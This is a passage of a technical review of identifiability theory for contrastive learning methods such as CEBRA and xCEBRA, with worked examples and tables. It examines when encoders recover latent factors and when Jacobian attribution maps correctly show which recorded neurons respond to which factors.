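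Even when latent factors are independent, samples alone may not be enough to identify them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) take two independent standard normal factors and rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by π radians for every unit of distance from it. All points on a circle around the origin rotate by the same angle, and the density is constant on each circle, so the twisted factors are also independent and standard normal. Any function of the true factors is also a function of the twisted ones, so either pair could have produced the samples.

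Non-normality helps identify the factors in linear ICA, but not when the mixing is nonlinear. Any continuous factor can be made normal by a function of that factor alone. Applying these functions, rotating the resulting normal factors, and then inverting the functions gives new factors that have the original distributions but mix the old factors.

Nonlinear independent component analysis, the field that studies this problem, therefore looks for further information in the data, such as time order. Suppose the true factors drift by small random steps that are equally large in every direction. At a distance of 2 from the origin, an outward step of 0.1 becomes a step of about 0.65 in the twisted coordinates, because the point also turns, while a step of 0.1 along the circle remains 0.1. The steps of the twisted factors are therefore larger in some directions than in others, so an analyst who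 knows that the true factors move equally in every direction can reject the twisted ones.

A measured auxiliary variable also links recordings made under similar conditions, such as all those from one corner of a box. A 2019 result by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner requires the factors to be independent of each other given this variable, and the variable to affect their distributions in sufficiently diverse ways.

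### The InfoNCE loss and its minimum

Contrastive training uses this information by giving the encoder pairs of recordings. For each reference recording x, the algorithm draws one related recording x⁺ (the positive sample) from a density p(y|x) and N unrelated recordings x₁⁻, …, x_N⁻ (the negative samples) from a density q(y|x). The score of a pair is ψ(x, y) = φ(f(x), f(y)), where f is the encoder and φ is a similarity measure. Two common choices for φ are the negative squared distance and the dot product of vectors scaled to length 1.

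The InfoNCE loss is the average over the data of

−ψ(x, x⁺) + log Σⱼ exp ψ(x, xⱼ⁻).

The contrastive loss is low when the related recording scores higher than the unrelated ones. In the generalized version that CEBRA and xCEBRA use, the user can design both the distribution p that related recordings are sampled from and the distribution q for unrelated ones.

To find the minimum, let N grow. The sum approaches N times Z(x), the average of exp ψ(x, y) over unrelated recordings, so the loss minus log N approaches the average of −ψ over related pairs plus log Z(x). Now define

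r(y|x) = q(y|x) exp ψ(x, y) / Z(x).

This is a probability density, since dividing by Z(x) makes it integrate to 1. Solving for ψ and substituting gives

loss − log N = KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q),

averaged over x. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two densities are equal. Training can change only r, so the loss is lowest when r equals p, which means

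ψ(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + C(x),

where C can be any function of the reference recording. The best score is therefore the log of how much likelier y is as a related partner than as an unrelated one. The lowest possible loss is log N − KL(p‖q).

Suppose a rat is always in one of four corners, each equally likely, and related recordings always come from the same corner. The ratio p/q is 4 for every related pair, so KL(p‖q) is log 4, or 1.39. With N = 5,000, log N is 8.52, so the loss can fall to 7.13.

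### From a density ratio to a linear map

The ratio depends on the latent states but not on how the neurons encode them. Changing variables from z to x multiplies both densities by the same volume factor, which cancels, provided that g maps different states to different recordings. The encoder therefore has to reproduce a property of the latent process.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved what follows from this. In one version of their result, the factors are uniformly distributed over a convex region such as a box, and unrelated samples are random draws from it. Related samples have a density proportional to exp(−δ(z, z′)), where δ is a distance, and the similarity measure is −δ applied to the encoder's outputs. As before, h = f∘g maps the true factors to the estimated ones. At the minimum,

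δ(h(z), h(z′)) = δ(z, z′) + a term that depends only on z.

Setting z′ = z makes both distances zero, so the extra term is zero. Hence h preserves the distance between any two latent states. On a convex region, such a map must be linear apart from a constant shift. With a single factor, for example, h(z) can only be z or −z plus a constant. h cannot cube z, because cubing moves the points 1 and 2 to 1 and 8, which are 7 apart.

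The form of δ determines what ambiguity remains. If the steps are normally distributed, δ is the squared distance, which every rotation preserves, so rotations remain ambiguous. If the steps are Laplace-distributed, δ is the sum of absolute differences, which a rotation changes, so only reordering, sign flips and rescaling remain. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a version for factors on a sphere, which measures similarity by the dot product and again leaves a rotation or reflection undetermined.

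The recordings leave open which coordinates to use for the factors, and the assumption about steps selects those in which steps have the same distribution everywhere. If a factor's steps grow in proportion to its size, the steps of its logarithm have the same distribution at every size, so training would recover the logarithm, provided the logarithm also meets the other assumptions. Replacing a factor with its logarithm does not change the zero pattern. A linear map that mixes position with heading can change it, and whether training prevents such mixing depends on the choice of pairs.

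### Choosing the pairs

In the time-based mode, the algorithm picks a random moment t and pairs it with the next moment, t + 1. It draws unrelated samples from random moments. This mode needs no labels and assumes only that the factors change gradually in a known way.

The supervised mode uses an auxiliary variable c and draws a related pair in three steps:

1. Pick a random moment and read off c, such as a position of 50 cm along a track.
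2. Pick another random moment and note how much c changed from there to the next sample, such as +3 cm.
3. Search the whole recording for the moment when c came closest to 53 cm, and use it as the partner.

The partner sample may come from minutes later, when the rat was running at a different speed. Because the user designs the distribution of label changes, they can easily choose a similarity measure that matches it. According to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, the encoder then recovers the auxiliary variable up to a linear map. If the latent factor is a distorted version of the measured position, the encoder recovers the measured position, which has the same zero pattern by block.

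The hybrid mode divides the encoder's outputs into blocks. Each auxiliary variable has its own block and loss term, and further dimensions are left for an unmeasured factor. In their synthetic tests, Schneider and colleagues apply the time-based term to all the outputs together. To see how this separates the factors, suppose there are two, each one-dimensional, and the supervised term gives f₁ = z₁. The time-based term requires the whole output to be linear in the factors, so f₂ = az₁ + bz₂ for some a and b. If z₁ changes by 1 and z₂ stays fixed, the squared distance is 1 + a² between the outputs and 1 between the latent states. These must be equal, so a is zero and f₂ contains only the unmeasured factor.

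This argument requires the two loss terms to be compatible. The outputs for position must be linear in both the measured position and the latent factor, which is possible only if these two are linear functions of each other. Schneider and colleagues say that if they are not, one can train separate parts of the output, and the independence of the factors still keeps these parts distinct. This is less convincing, because neighbouring moments are similar in every slow factor, including position, so nothing stops a part trained only on time from encoding position too.

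### A check for unrelated auxiliary variables

Theorem 1 of Schneider and colleagues concerns an auxiliary variable that is independent of the latent factors, such as a series of lottery numbers. Choosing partners by lottery number is the same as choosing them at random, so related and unrelated pairs have the same density. The ratio of the two densities is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best score is constant. The loss stays at log N (8.52 for their batches of 5,000 samples), and the encoder maps every recording to the same point.

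The CEBRA preprint instead says that unrelated labels produce points spread evenly over a sphere, with a loss of about log N. For an ordinary sphere, with an unscaled dot product as the similarity measure, the average of exp ψ is 1.175, so the loss is log N + 0.16. Collapse to a single point is the true minimum, with a loss of exactly log N, but the preprint notes that training from random starting weights typically doesn't reach it. A loss near log N is therefore a better sign of unrelated labels than a visible collapse.

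With unlimited data, a loss below log N shows that the auxiliary variable and the recordings are related, but not that the variable drives the neurons. If one side of the box is warmer, floor temperature will give a loss below log N in a recording of pure place cells. So will a variable with two components, where one is position and the other is a random number.

Slow drift in the auxiliary variable can also make the loss misleading. Suppose the variable is the air pressure outside, which falls steadily during the session. The moments with the closest pressure are then also close in time, so the rat's position is similar in them. The loss can therefore fall well below log N even though air pressure has nothing to do with the neurons.

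In a finite recording, a flexible network can memorise training pairs. Comparing the result with one from shuffled labels helps detect this. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* made this comparison using recordings from rats on a 1.6-metre track. Shuffled labels gave a considerably higher loss and a median position decoding error of 44.7 cm, compared with 5.8 cm for the true labels. But shuffling also destroys slow drift in the labels, so an unrelated variable that drifts slowly, such as air pressure, would probably pass this test as well. Shifting the labels in time would be a stricter comparison, because it keeps their drift.

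A low loss does not confirm the assumptions behind the linear map. In the supervised mode, the user knows the distributions of the labels and can estimate the lowest possible loss, so a loss that stays far above that minimum is a warning. But in the time-based mode, the minimum depends on the unknown latent process.

### Injective mixing and independent factors

The volume factors cancel only if the mixing function is injective, meaning that different latent states give different recordings. Whether this holds depends on which cells the electrodes reach. If none of the recorded cells respond to heading, for example, training cannot recover heading. The model x = g(z) also leaves out the noise of real neurons. The CEBRA preprint tested recovery under noise with 100 simulated neurons, two latent factors and Poisson noise in the spike counts. CEBRA recovered the factors better than the three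 comparison methods, so such noise need not ruin recovery, although the proof doesn't cover it.

The encoder also needs enough outputs. When Klindt and colleagues trained encoders with fewer outputs than the eight true factors, each encoder recovered only about as many factors as it had outputs. Encoders with extra outputs did not have this problem.

Schneider and colleagues further assume that each factor's next value depends only on that factor's current value. Their own example of a running rat violates this assumption, because where the rat will be in a tenth of a second depends on its present speed and heading as well as its position. The assumption also fails for any other quantity whose rate of change is a latent factor.

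The supervised mode is less prone to this problem. Suppose heading is correlated with position. Choosing a partner by position then makes its heading more predictable, but random samples from the same position have the same distribution of headings. That distribution appears in both p and q, so it cancels, and their ratio depends on position alone. This holds only if the recording determines position exactly.

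Matthes and colleagues proved linear recovery for the time-based mode under weaker conditions, which allow correlated factors and partly dependent changes. They add a learned function to the similarity measure to account for the dependence. In a simulation with ten factors in correlated pairs, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was above 99 percent, and it was just as high with ordinary InfoNCE. However, their model still assumes that related samples scatter around the current state according to a distance, which is not true of a rat that keeps running north.

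### The size and shape of the steps

The similarity measure has to match the distribution of the steps, which researchers usually don't know. Zimmermann and colleagues tested mismatches between the two, using ten latent factors, and measured how well a linear map of the outputs predicted the true factors.

| True factors | True steps | Steps assumed by the loss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher (a bell shape on the sphere) | The same | 99.4% |
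| Uniform on a sphere | Laplace | Von Mises–Fisher | 99.9% |
| Uniform in a box | Laplace | Normal | 99.6% |
| Normal, unbounded | Normal | Normal | 98.8% |
| Laplace, unbounded | Normal | Normal | 98.1% |

Recovery is almost perfect in every row, although only the first row satisfies all the assumptions. Recovery of individual factors depended more on the setup. When the loss assumed normal steps and the outputs were unbounded, the average correlation with single factors was only about 60 percent, as expected when rotations remain possible. Confining the outputs to a box raised it to almost 100 percent, because rotated outputs would no longer fit in the box.

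Latent factors are harder to recover from natural data. Matthes and colleagues tested their version of InfoNCE on outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, in which most changes are small and a few are large. It reached correlations of 76 to 81 percent with single factors when they modeled the changes with a Laplace distribution, and 68 to 69 percent when they used a normal distribution.

In the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, the steps between related samples had various shapes but were equally large for all factors. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) dropped that condition in *InfoNCE*. They simulated ten factors on a sphere and let five of them change more between related samples than the other five. Ordinary InfoNCE lost the more variable factors almost completely, with an R² near zero. Their alternative, AnInfoNCE, learns a separate weight for each output dimension and recovered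 both groups. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet photographs, it also recovered more of the information that InfoNCE lost, but classification accuracy fell.

This mismatch is the most serious, because real factors rarely change at equal rates. A rat, for example, can turn its head much faster than it can cross a box. The sphere is part of the cause, because an encoder with unrestricted outputs can stretch the slower factors until all the factors change at the same rate, and stretching is still a linear map. An encoder whose outputs must lie on a sphere can't do this. CEBRA used outputs on a sphere in most of its analyses, so the result of Rusak and colleagues applies directly to them. It applies less to xCEBRA with squared distances, which Schneider and colleagues recommend for factors that follow a random walk.

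### Uniform distributions and real behaviour

Schneider and colleagues don't require uniformly distributed factors when they define the data-generating process, but their proof relies on an earlier result that does. If a rat spends most of its time along the walls, places near the walls are common among the unrelated samples. The density q is then not constant, and the optimal score reflects how often the rat visits a place as well as how far away it is. Matthes and colleagues show that their learned function can correct for this, though leaving out the correction made little difference in their simulations.

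Zimmermann and colleagues found a limit to this robustness. As they concentrated the factors around one point, recovery dropped sharply once the factors as a whole varied less than the steps between related samples. A related sample is then no closer to the reference than a random one. Matthes and colleagues also observed problems with very small steps, which they attribute to numerical trouble with the exponentials in the loss. The time between paired samples should therefore be neither too short nor too long.

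Klindt and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that goal-directed behaviour can break recovery. They studied LeJEPA, a method that pulls related outputs together and keeps the distribution of outputs normal instead of using unrelated samples. They proved that LeJEPA recovers normal factors up to a rotation and that, among processes with independent factors, a stable distribution and additive noise, only those with normal factors are guaranteed linear recovery. This is consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem for uniform factors, which concerns a different loss. In simulations, however, linear recovery with InfoNCE was also best for normal factors.

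They then trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles were drawn from a normal distribution, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from trajectories of the arm reaching for targets, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the outputs. Decoding the angles from the outputs worked better, with an R² of about 0.8 for each joint at the best time gap. A researcher who checks only whether behaviour can be decoded would therefore overestimate how linear the map is.

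This test violated several assumptions at once, since the angles were not normally distributed, the two joints moved at different rates, and angles wrap around. It also used LeJEPA instead of InfoNCE, so it is indirect evidence about xCEBRA. Still, the movements of an animal looking for food are more like those of the reaching arm than like random draws. The CEBRA preprint suggests designing unbiased experiments to make the factors uniform, which is feasible for position in an open box but hardly for speed.

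### Finite data and imperfect training

All these theorems assume that the encoder has reached the exact minimum of its training loss with unlimited data. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general weakness of identifiability theory, which has almost no finite-sample analysis. They also call the usual latent spaces and step distributions unrealistic. That criticism mainly concerns photographs, where related pairs are made by cropping and recolouring an image, and it applies only partly to recordings, where pairs are chosen by time.

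Recovery can get worse as the number of factors grows. In simulations by Klindt and colleagues, InfoNCE reached an R² of 0.9999 with 16 normally distributed factors but only 0.65 with 64, below the 0.74 achieved by a linear regression on the raw observations. They attribute the drop to a fixed setting in the similarity measure, not to a failure of identifiability. Schneider and colleagues tested xCEBRA with four to nine latent dimensions, where this problem is less likely to appear.

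For LeJEPA with normal factors, Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfectly trained encoder. If the outputs have the right covariance and the loss exceeds its minimum by e, the mean squared error after the best rotation is at most D + D², where

D = e / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

and ρ is the correlation between a factor's values in related samples. Take a single factor with variance 1 and an excess loss of 0.018. With ρ = 0.9 the bound is 0.11, which is useful. With ρ = 0.99 it is 1.74, which is larger than the variance of the factor and so says nothing. Slowly changing factors therefore require much more exact training.

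Even a tight bound of this kind covers only the recovered factors and not the encoder's derivatives, from which xCEBRA computes its map.

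## From recovered factors to the zeros of the Jacobian

Theorem 2 of Schneider and colleagues extends the guarantee from the recovered factors to the encoder's derivatives. It assumes that the data follow the model x = g(z) and that a differentiable encoder f minimises the contrastive loss together with the Jacobian penalty. The theorem states that, in the limit of infinite data, the Inverted Neuron Gradient J_f^+ has zeros in the same places as J_g.

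### The proof

1. At the minimum of the contrastive loss, the encoder recovers the factors up to a linear map: f(g(z)) = Bz. The matrix B is invertible and block-diagonal, so it does not mix blocks. (The theorem as printed has g(f(x)) = Bx, which reverses the two functions. The proof uses the correct order.)
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to z gives J_f J_g = B. Multiplying on the right by B⁻¹ gives J_f (J_g B⁻¹) = I, so J_f is a left inverse of J_g B⁻¹.
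3. With more neurons than latent dimensions, J_g B⁻¹ has infinitely many left inverses. Each one equals the pseudo-inverse plus a matrix V whose rows point straight off the data surface. The rows of the pseudo-inverse lie along the surface, so by Pythagoras' theorem the sum of squared entries of J_f is that of the pseudo-inverse plus that of V. The Jacobian penalty makes this sum as small as possible, which leaves V = 0.
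4. J_f is then the pseudo-inverse of J_g B⁻¹, and taking the pseudo-inverse again returns the original matrix:

J_f^+ = J_g B⁻¹.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is needed. When x₁ = x₂ = z, all three of these encoders recover z:

| Encoder | Gradient | Sum of squares | Pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 6x₁ − 5x₂ | (6, −5) | 61 | (0.10, −0.08) |

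Only the smallest gradient inverts to the true column, (1, 1).

A decoder, a second network that reconstructs the recording from f(x), would not need the penalty. Its inputs fill a region of latent space, so the data determine its derivatives, and its Jacobian is J_g B⁻¹ whichever encoder is used. The regression of Haufe and colleagues is the linear version, and it returns (1, 1) for all three encoders in the table because they all give the same estimate of z. The drawback of a decoder is that it is another network to train, with errors of its own.

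The third step of the proof minimises the sum of squares at each data point separately, whereas training has to find a single function for all of them. Schneider and colleagues do not discuss this, but if the surface is smooth, a single function can reach the minimum at every data point. Near the surface, this function moves each input to the nearest point g(z) on the surface and returns Bz. Its output does not change when an input moves perpendicular to the surface, so V = 0 at every data point.

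The second step implies that changing the factors in any direction changes the recording at a nonzero rate. Injective mixing does not guarantee this. A single neuron with x = z³ has a different activity for every z, but its derivative is zero at z = 0. The encoder that recovers z is a cube root, which has no finite derivative at x = 0. The theorem assumes a differentiable encoder, which implicitly excludes such processes.

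### Which zeros survive

In J_g B⁻¹, an invertible matrix multiplies each neuron's entries for a block, so the resulting entries are all zero exactly when the original entries are all zero. J_f^+ therefore shows exactly which neurons respond to which blocks. When a block has one dimension, B⁻¹ rescales its column, so every zero in that column stays zero.

Single zeros inside a larger block are not safe. Suppose B rotates the two position dimensions by 45 degrees:

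| Neuron responds to | True entries | Entries in J_f^+ |
|---|---|---|
| East–west position only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Both directions equally | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first neuron loses its zero and the second gains a false one. This check is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's equation. In the next line of the published proof, J_f^+ is concluded to be proportional to J_g, and according to the proof sketch, multiplying by the inverse does not move any zeros. That is true for one-dimensional blocks, but for larger blocks the proof establishes only which blocks are zero.

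The Jacobian penalty does not help find the right axes, because rotating the outputs leaves the sum of squared entries unchanged. For the same reason, a rotation does not change the length of a neuron's row within a block. This length is 1 for the first neuron and 1.41 for the second, before and after the rotation. A researcher who reports this length instead of the individual entries claims only what the theorem supports.

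If a camera has measured the rat's position, one can also regress that position on the encoder's outputs and turn the axes to match. This isn't possible for an unmeasured factor. Schneider and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the user specifies the directions within a block to attribute to. They add that a contrastive algorithm by Hyvärinen and colleagues could in theory recover each factor individually, up to order and an invertible function, but it would require stricter conditions and more complex training.

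Another option is to assume more about the process. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) starts from an encoder that has recovered the factors up to an unknown linear map, as contrastive training does. It assumes that different factors change the observations in perpendicular directions, and it looks for a linear map of the outputs that makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian perpendicular too. This recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling if there are two points between which the squared length of each row changes by a different ratio. One point is not enough, because two perpendicular rows of equal length stay perpendicular when we rotate the outputs. If their lengths at a second point are 1 and 2, rotating the outputs by 45 degrees makes the rows no longer perpendicular there.

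It is doubtful whether brain recordings satisfy both conditions. In a dense and even population of place cells, moving east and moving north would change the activity in nearly perpendicular directions. But it would be about equally sensitive to both movements everywhere, so the two ratios would be nearly equal and the rotation would remain.

### Separation matters more than linearity

The guarantee depends on B being zero outside its blocks. Suppose the first output is z₁ but the second is z₂ + 0.5z₁, because some of the first factor leaked into it during training. A neuron that responds only to z₂ has true entries (0, 1), but J_g B⁻¹ gives (−0.5, 1). The false score appears under the first factor, even though the error is in the estimate of the second. The false score is proportional to the size of the leak.

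The block-level zero pattern is also preserved when the encoder returns a nonlinear invertible function of each block. The chain rule then gives J_f^+ = J_g J_h⁻¹, where J_h is the Jacobian of h = f∘g. J_h can vary from point to point, but it is always block-diagonal.

The theorem therefore holds more widely than its proof suggests. In the robot-arm test of Klindt and colleagues, the outputs were far from linear in the joint angles. That alone would not have disrupted a zero pattern, as long as each output depended on only one joint. A researcher who wants to check the premise should therefore look for outputs that depend on more than one factor before treating a low linear R² as a problem.

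### Noise

The third step of the proof relies on the model x = g(z) having no noise. The contrastive loss is then the same for every V, so the penalty can remove V without increasing this loss. If the model had noise, an encoder would estimate the factors best by giving more weight to reliable neurons.

Suppose neuron 1 follows z₁, neuron 2 follows z₂ and neuron 3 follows z₁ + z₂. Each neuron also has a little independent noise, whose standard deviation is half as large for neuron 3 as for the other two. The table compares J_g with the pseudo-inverse of the Jacobian of the most accurate linear encoder.

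| | True entry, z₁ | True entry, z₂ | Inverted, z₁ | Inverted, z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.36 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Neurons 1 and 2 each get a false link more than half as strong as their true one. Reducing the noise doesn't remove these false links, because the best weights depend only on the ratio of the noise levels, as long as all of them are small compared with the factors. The encoder with the smallest Jacobian would give the true map, and its error variance is only 5 percent higher than that of the best-fitting encoder. So the map is right only if the penalty is strong enough to favor this slightly worse fit. If the neurons are equally noisy, the two encoders are the same and the false links disappear.

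Noise that several neurons share, however, behaves like one more latent factor, and the encoder has to recover it along with the others, as in the two-sensor example with the heartbeat.

Schneider and colleagues tested six levels of Gaussian noise on simulated rat recordings and report excellent results. The tests varied the overall noise level but not the differences between neurons, so they provide little evidence about the case in the table.

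### The number of latent dimensions

The proof assumes that B is square, which requires exactly as many outputs as latent dimensions. If there are too few outputs, the inversion leaves out a factor, and its effects can appear in the columns of the other factors.

Inverting J_f can magnify small gradients in spare outputs. In the two-neuron process, suppose the first output is correctly learned as ½x₁ + ½x₂ and the second is spare. If training leaves the spare output with a gradient of (0.001, 0) instead of exactly zero, J_f becomes invertible, and its inverse has the columns (0, 2) and (1000, −1000). The first column should be (1, 1), so a nearly constant output makes neuron 1 appear disconnected from the factor. One can discard very small components of J_f before inverting it, but this requires another cut-off.

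Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the number of outputs by consistency. They train the model twice with different random seeds, align the two sets of outputs with a linear map and a shift, and measure how well one set predicts the other. This method needs no ground truth. They tested it on synthetic data with two factors of three dimensions each, using between 2 and 10 outputs and ten seeds. With time-based training, consistency rose from 80–85 percent with 2 outputs to almost 100 percent with 5 and 6, and then fell. With supervised training on the one measured factor, consistency fell beyond 3 outputs, the correct number.

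The results for hybrid training were less clear. The best results came with 3 and 2 outputs for the two parts, 2 and 3, or 2 and 2, although the true numbers were 3 and 3. Consistency closely tracked the accuracy of the attribution maps in these tests, so it is a useful guide to the number of outputs, though it can lead to a choice slightly below the true number. The experiments on simulated and real rat recordings used 14 outputs, 4 of them for two-dimensional position. The proof as written does not cover an encoder with spare outputs for position.

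### The strength of the penalty

The proof needs the encoder with the smallest Jacobian among those that minimise the contrastive loss. Actual training minimises the sum

contrastive loss + λ × (sum of squared entries of J_f),

averaged over the data. Schneider and colleagues call this a relaxation of the exact problem. For any λ above zero, training can trade a slightly higher contrastive loss for a smaller Jacobian.

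The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate if we replace the contrastive loss with a squared error and take a linear process whose factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best encoder then satisfies

J_f^+ = J_g + λ(J_g^+)ᵀ,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For the two sensors x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the true entry of x₂ for the signal s is zero. The formula gives −λ, or −0.1 when λ = 0.1. The error vanishes with λ, but a λ close to zero gives training little reason to remove V in the first place.

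The penalty also affects weakly encoded factors most. If a factor changes the activity of a single neuron by only 0.1 per unit, an encoder needs a weight of 10 to recover it, which adds 100 to the sum of squares. In the squared-error version with λ = 0.1, the best output shrinks to 9 percent of the factor. A brain area may well encode some factors weakly, and a researcher could miss them.

Schneider and colleagues' rule is to use the largest λ that still allows the contrastive loss to stay at its minimum. In their synthetic experiments, they trained for 2,500 steps without the penalty to find that minimum, raised λ to 0.1 over the next 2,500, and continued training to step 20,000. This is sensible, but it depends on how small a rise in the loss one can detect, and a weak factor may contribute little to the loss. The penalty also lengthened hybrid training on the simulated rat data from 657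 to 996 seconds.

### From small scores to zeros

With finite data, the loss is only approximately at its minimum. Schneider and colleagues cite Wang and Isola's result that the gap between the contrastive loss and its limit shrinks like 1/√N, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. Their result describes the value of the loss, not the derivatives of the encoder.

The penalty also helps control the derivatives. Adding the earlier term sin(n²x)/n to an output hardly changes the output but raises its average squared slope by about n²/2, so training with the penalty would suppress it. More generally, if the outputs converge to Bz and the average sum of squared derivatives converges to its smallest possible value, the derivatives also converge, on average over the data. This is an advantage over ordinary training, but the result gives no rate of convergence, and Jacobian entries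 that converge to zero are still not zero in any recording.

Someone therefore has to choose a cut-off. Schneider and colleagues sum the absolute value of each entry of J_f^+ over all samples and count the entry as nonzero if the total exceeds a threshold ε. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, as they otherwise would for a head direction cell on either side of its preferred direction. Using the maximum over samples instead of the sum worked considerably worse, and the median worked about as well as the mean. The sum puts narrowly tuned cells at a disadvantage, since a place cell active in 5 percent of the box gets a twentieth of the score of a cell with the same slopes everywhere.

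When they need a single threshold, they standardise the scores and cut at zero, which is the average score. This is practical but has no connection with the theorem. Unless all scores are equal, some lie above the average and some below, so the rule always finds both connected and unconnected neurons. Take four neurons that all respond to speed, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The average is 2, so the rule classifies three of them as unconnected to speed. Each factor should also have its own threshold, since the scale of each column is arbitrary.

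### Sparse and spread-out Jacobians

Other researchers have looked for assumptions that determine the entries inside a block. One candidate is that the true Jacobian has few nonzero entries. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues prove that if a fitted model reproduces the distribution of the data, and the Jacobian of its mixing function has no more nonzero entries than the true one, then the two Jacobians have the same zero pattern up to the order of the columns. This result determines the zero pattern entry by entry and needs no auxiliary variable. Of the results discussed here, it is the closest alternative to Theorem 2.

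It also requires the rows of the Jacobian to vary enough across the data, as the rotation example shows. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) contain three nonzero entries. After the rotation they are (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0), which also contain three, so the two maps can't be distinguished by counting. If the second neuron's row is (1, 2) at another point, the rotated row there is (2.12, 0.71). Four entries of the rotated map are then nonzero somewhere in the dataset, compared with three for the true map, so choosing the map with fewer nonzero entries gives the right one. A linear process has the same Jacobian at every point, so it never provides this variation.

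Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, study a related pattern, namely which hidden concepts go with which class of observations, such as photographs of sharks or turtles. They prove that each class-dependent concept can be recovered up to order and an invertible function if the classes differ enough in the concepts they use. This result does not require a sparse link between these concepts and the pixels. Concepts that do not depend on the class can be recovered only as one block, unless one adds conditions on the zeros of the mixing function's Jacobian.

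They directly recover the zero pattern between classes and concepts, not the one between concepts and observations. In their example, sharks are predators with sleek bodies, turtles have shells, and both live in the ocean. Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts but not from each other, since both belong to sharks alone. A third class with only one of the two would help separate them. They acknowledge that if all dog breeds share the features "barks" and "furry", no comparison of breeds can isolate either one.

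A sparse Jacobian is a strong assumption for a brain area in which most cells respond a little to everything. Nguyen and Fu (2025) avoid it in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*. They treat each row of J_g as a point in a space with one axis per factor, and assume the points are spread widely inside a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The corners then determine the axes. This requires at least two observed variables per factor, one that the factor mainly pushes up and one that it mainly pushes down. The other variables may depend on every factor.

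Their method trains an encoder and a decoder together, maximizing the volume of the decoder's Jacobian while capping the sum of absolute values in each row. A rotation leaves the volume unchanged, so the cap determines the axes. Suppose four observed variables have the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cap is 1. Rotating by 45 degrees raises each row's sum to 1.41. Shrinking the rows to meet the cap then halves the volume, so the method selects the unrotated version. xCEBRA's penalty uses squares, so it is the same for every rotation.

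Nguyen and Fu prove that this recovers each factor up to order and an invertible function, so any zeros in the Jacobian are preserved entry by entry. A second theorem requires the spread only at finitely many, densely placed points. It shows that the error in the factors shrinks roughly like 1/√N, but it does not bound the error in the derivatives.

In simulations with three factors, the quality of recovery depended on the number of observed variables:

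| Observed variables | R², volume method | R², sparsity method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

This fits the theory, since more variables are more likely to reach the corners of the diamond. The method also matched five regulatory proteins almost perfectly from the simulated activity of 178 genes. However, Nguyen and Fu chose every method's settings using separate synthetic data whose true factors they knew, and an experimenter has no such data.

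### Maps between states and between brain regions

Two further guarantees concern Jacobians other than J_g. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) recover latent states from the internal representation of a video-generating model and ask which states influence which at the next moment, as a robot's speed affects its later position. They write the random part of each state's change as a function of the old and new states, and prove that its derivative with respect to an old state is zero exactly when that state has no influence. If the noise is added to the change, the Jacobian of an ordinary forecasting model has the same zeros.

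This is the zero pattern of the dynamics, which map states to states, so it does not show which pixels or neurons a state affects. Identifying it also requires recovering each state individually, because a rotation would mix the rows and columns. Sandilya and colleagues use two older contrastive methods to recover the states, and they state that their result does not cover the variant based on CEBRA's InfoNCE loss.

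In a simulation of falling bodies, the older methods recovered the graph of influences exactly, while the CEBRA variant scored 0.80 on F1, which balances missed and false links. For a simulated walking robot, one of the older methods scored 0.77 and the CEBRA variant 0.51. But Sandilya and colleagues gave every method the true number of influences on each state, and they aligned the recovered states with the known ones first. The correlation with single states was only about 0.7 even where the graph was perfect, so the alignment accounts for part of the accuracy that the theory attributes to identifiability.

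Wang and Qiao (2026), in *Identifiable Signed Causal Learning via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*, go straight from brain regions to brain regions. Their latent state z drifts at a rate μ(z) with equal random noise in all directions, and a decoder g produces the activity of each region. For a linear decoder, their map is

C = J_g J_μ J_g^+,

and a curved decoder adds a term for its second derivatives. Reading from right to left, a change in the regions' activity becomes a change in the latent state, which alters the drift, which alters how fast each region's activity rises or falls.

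They prove that the data determine the values and signs of C as well as its zeros. Under their assumptions, the latent state is identifiable up to a shift and a rotation or reflection Q. This replaces J_g by J_g Qᵀ, J_μ by QJ_μQᵀ and J_g^+ by QJ_g^+, and since QᵀQ = I, every Q cancels in C. This works because C maps observed variables to observed variables. J_g has latent coordinates on one side, so B cannot be cancelled from xCEBRA's map in a similar way.

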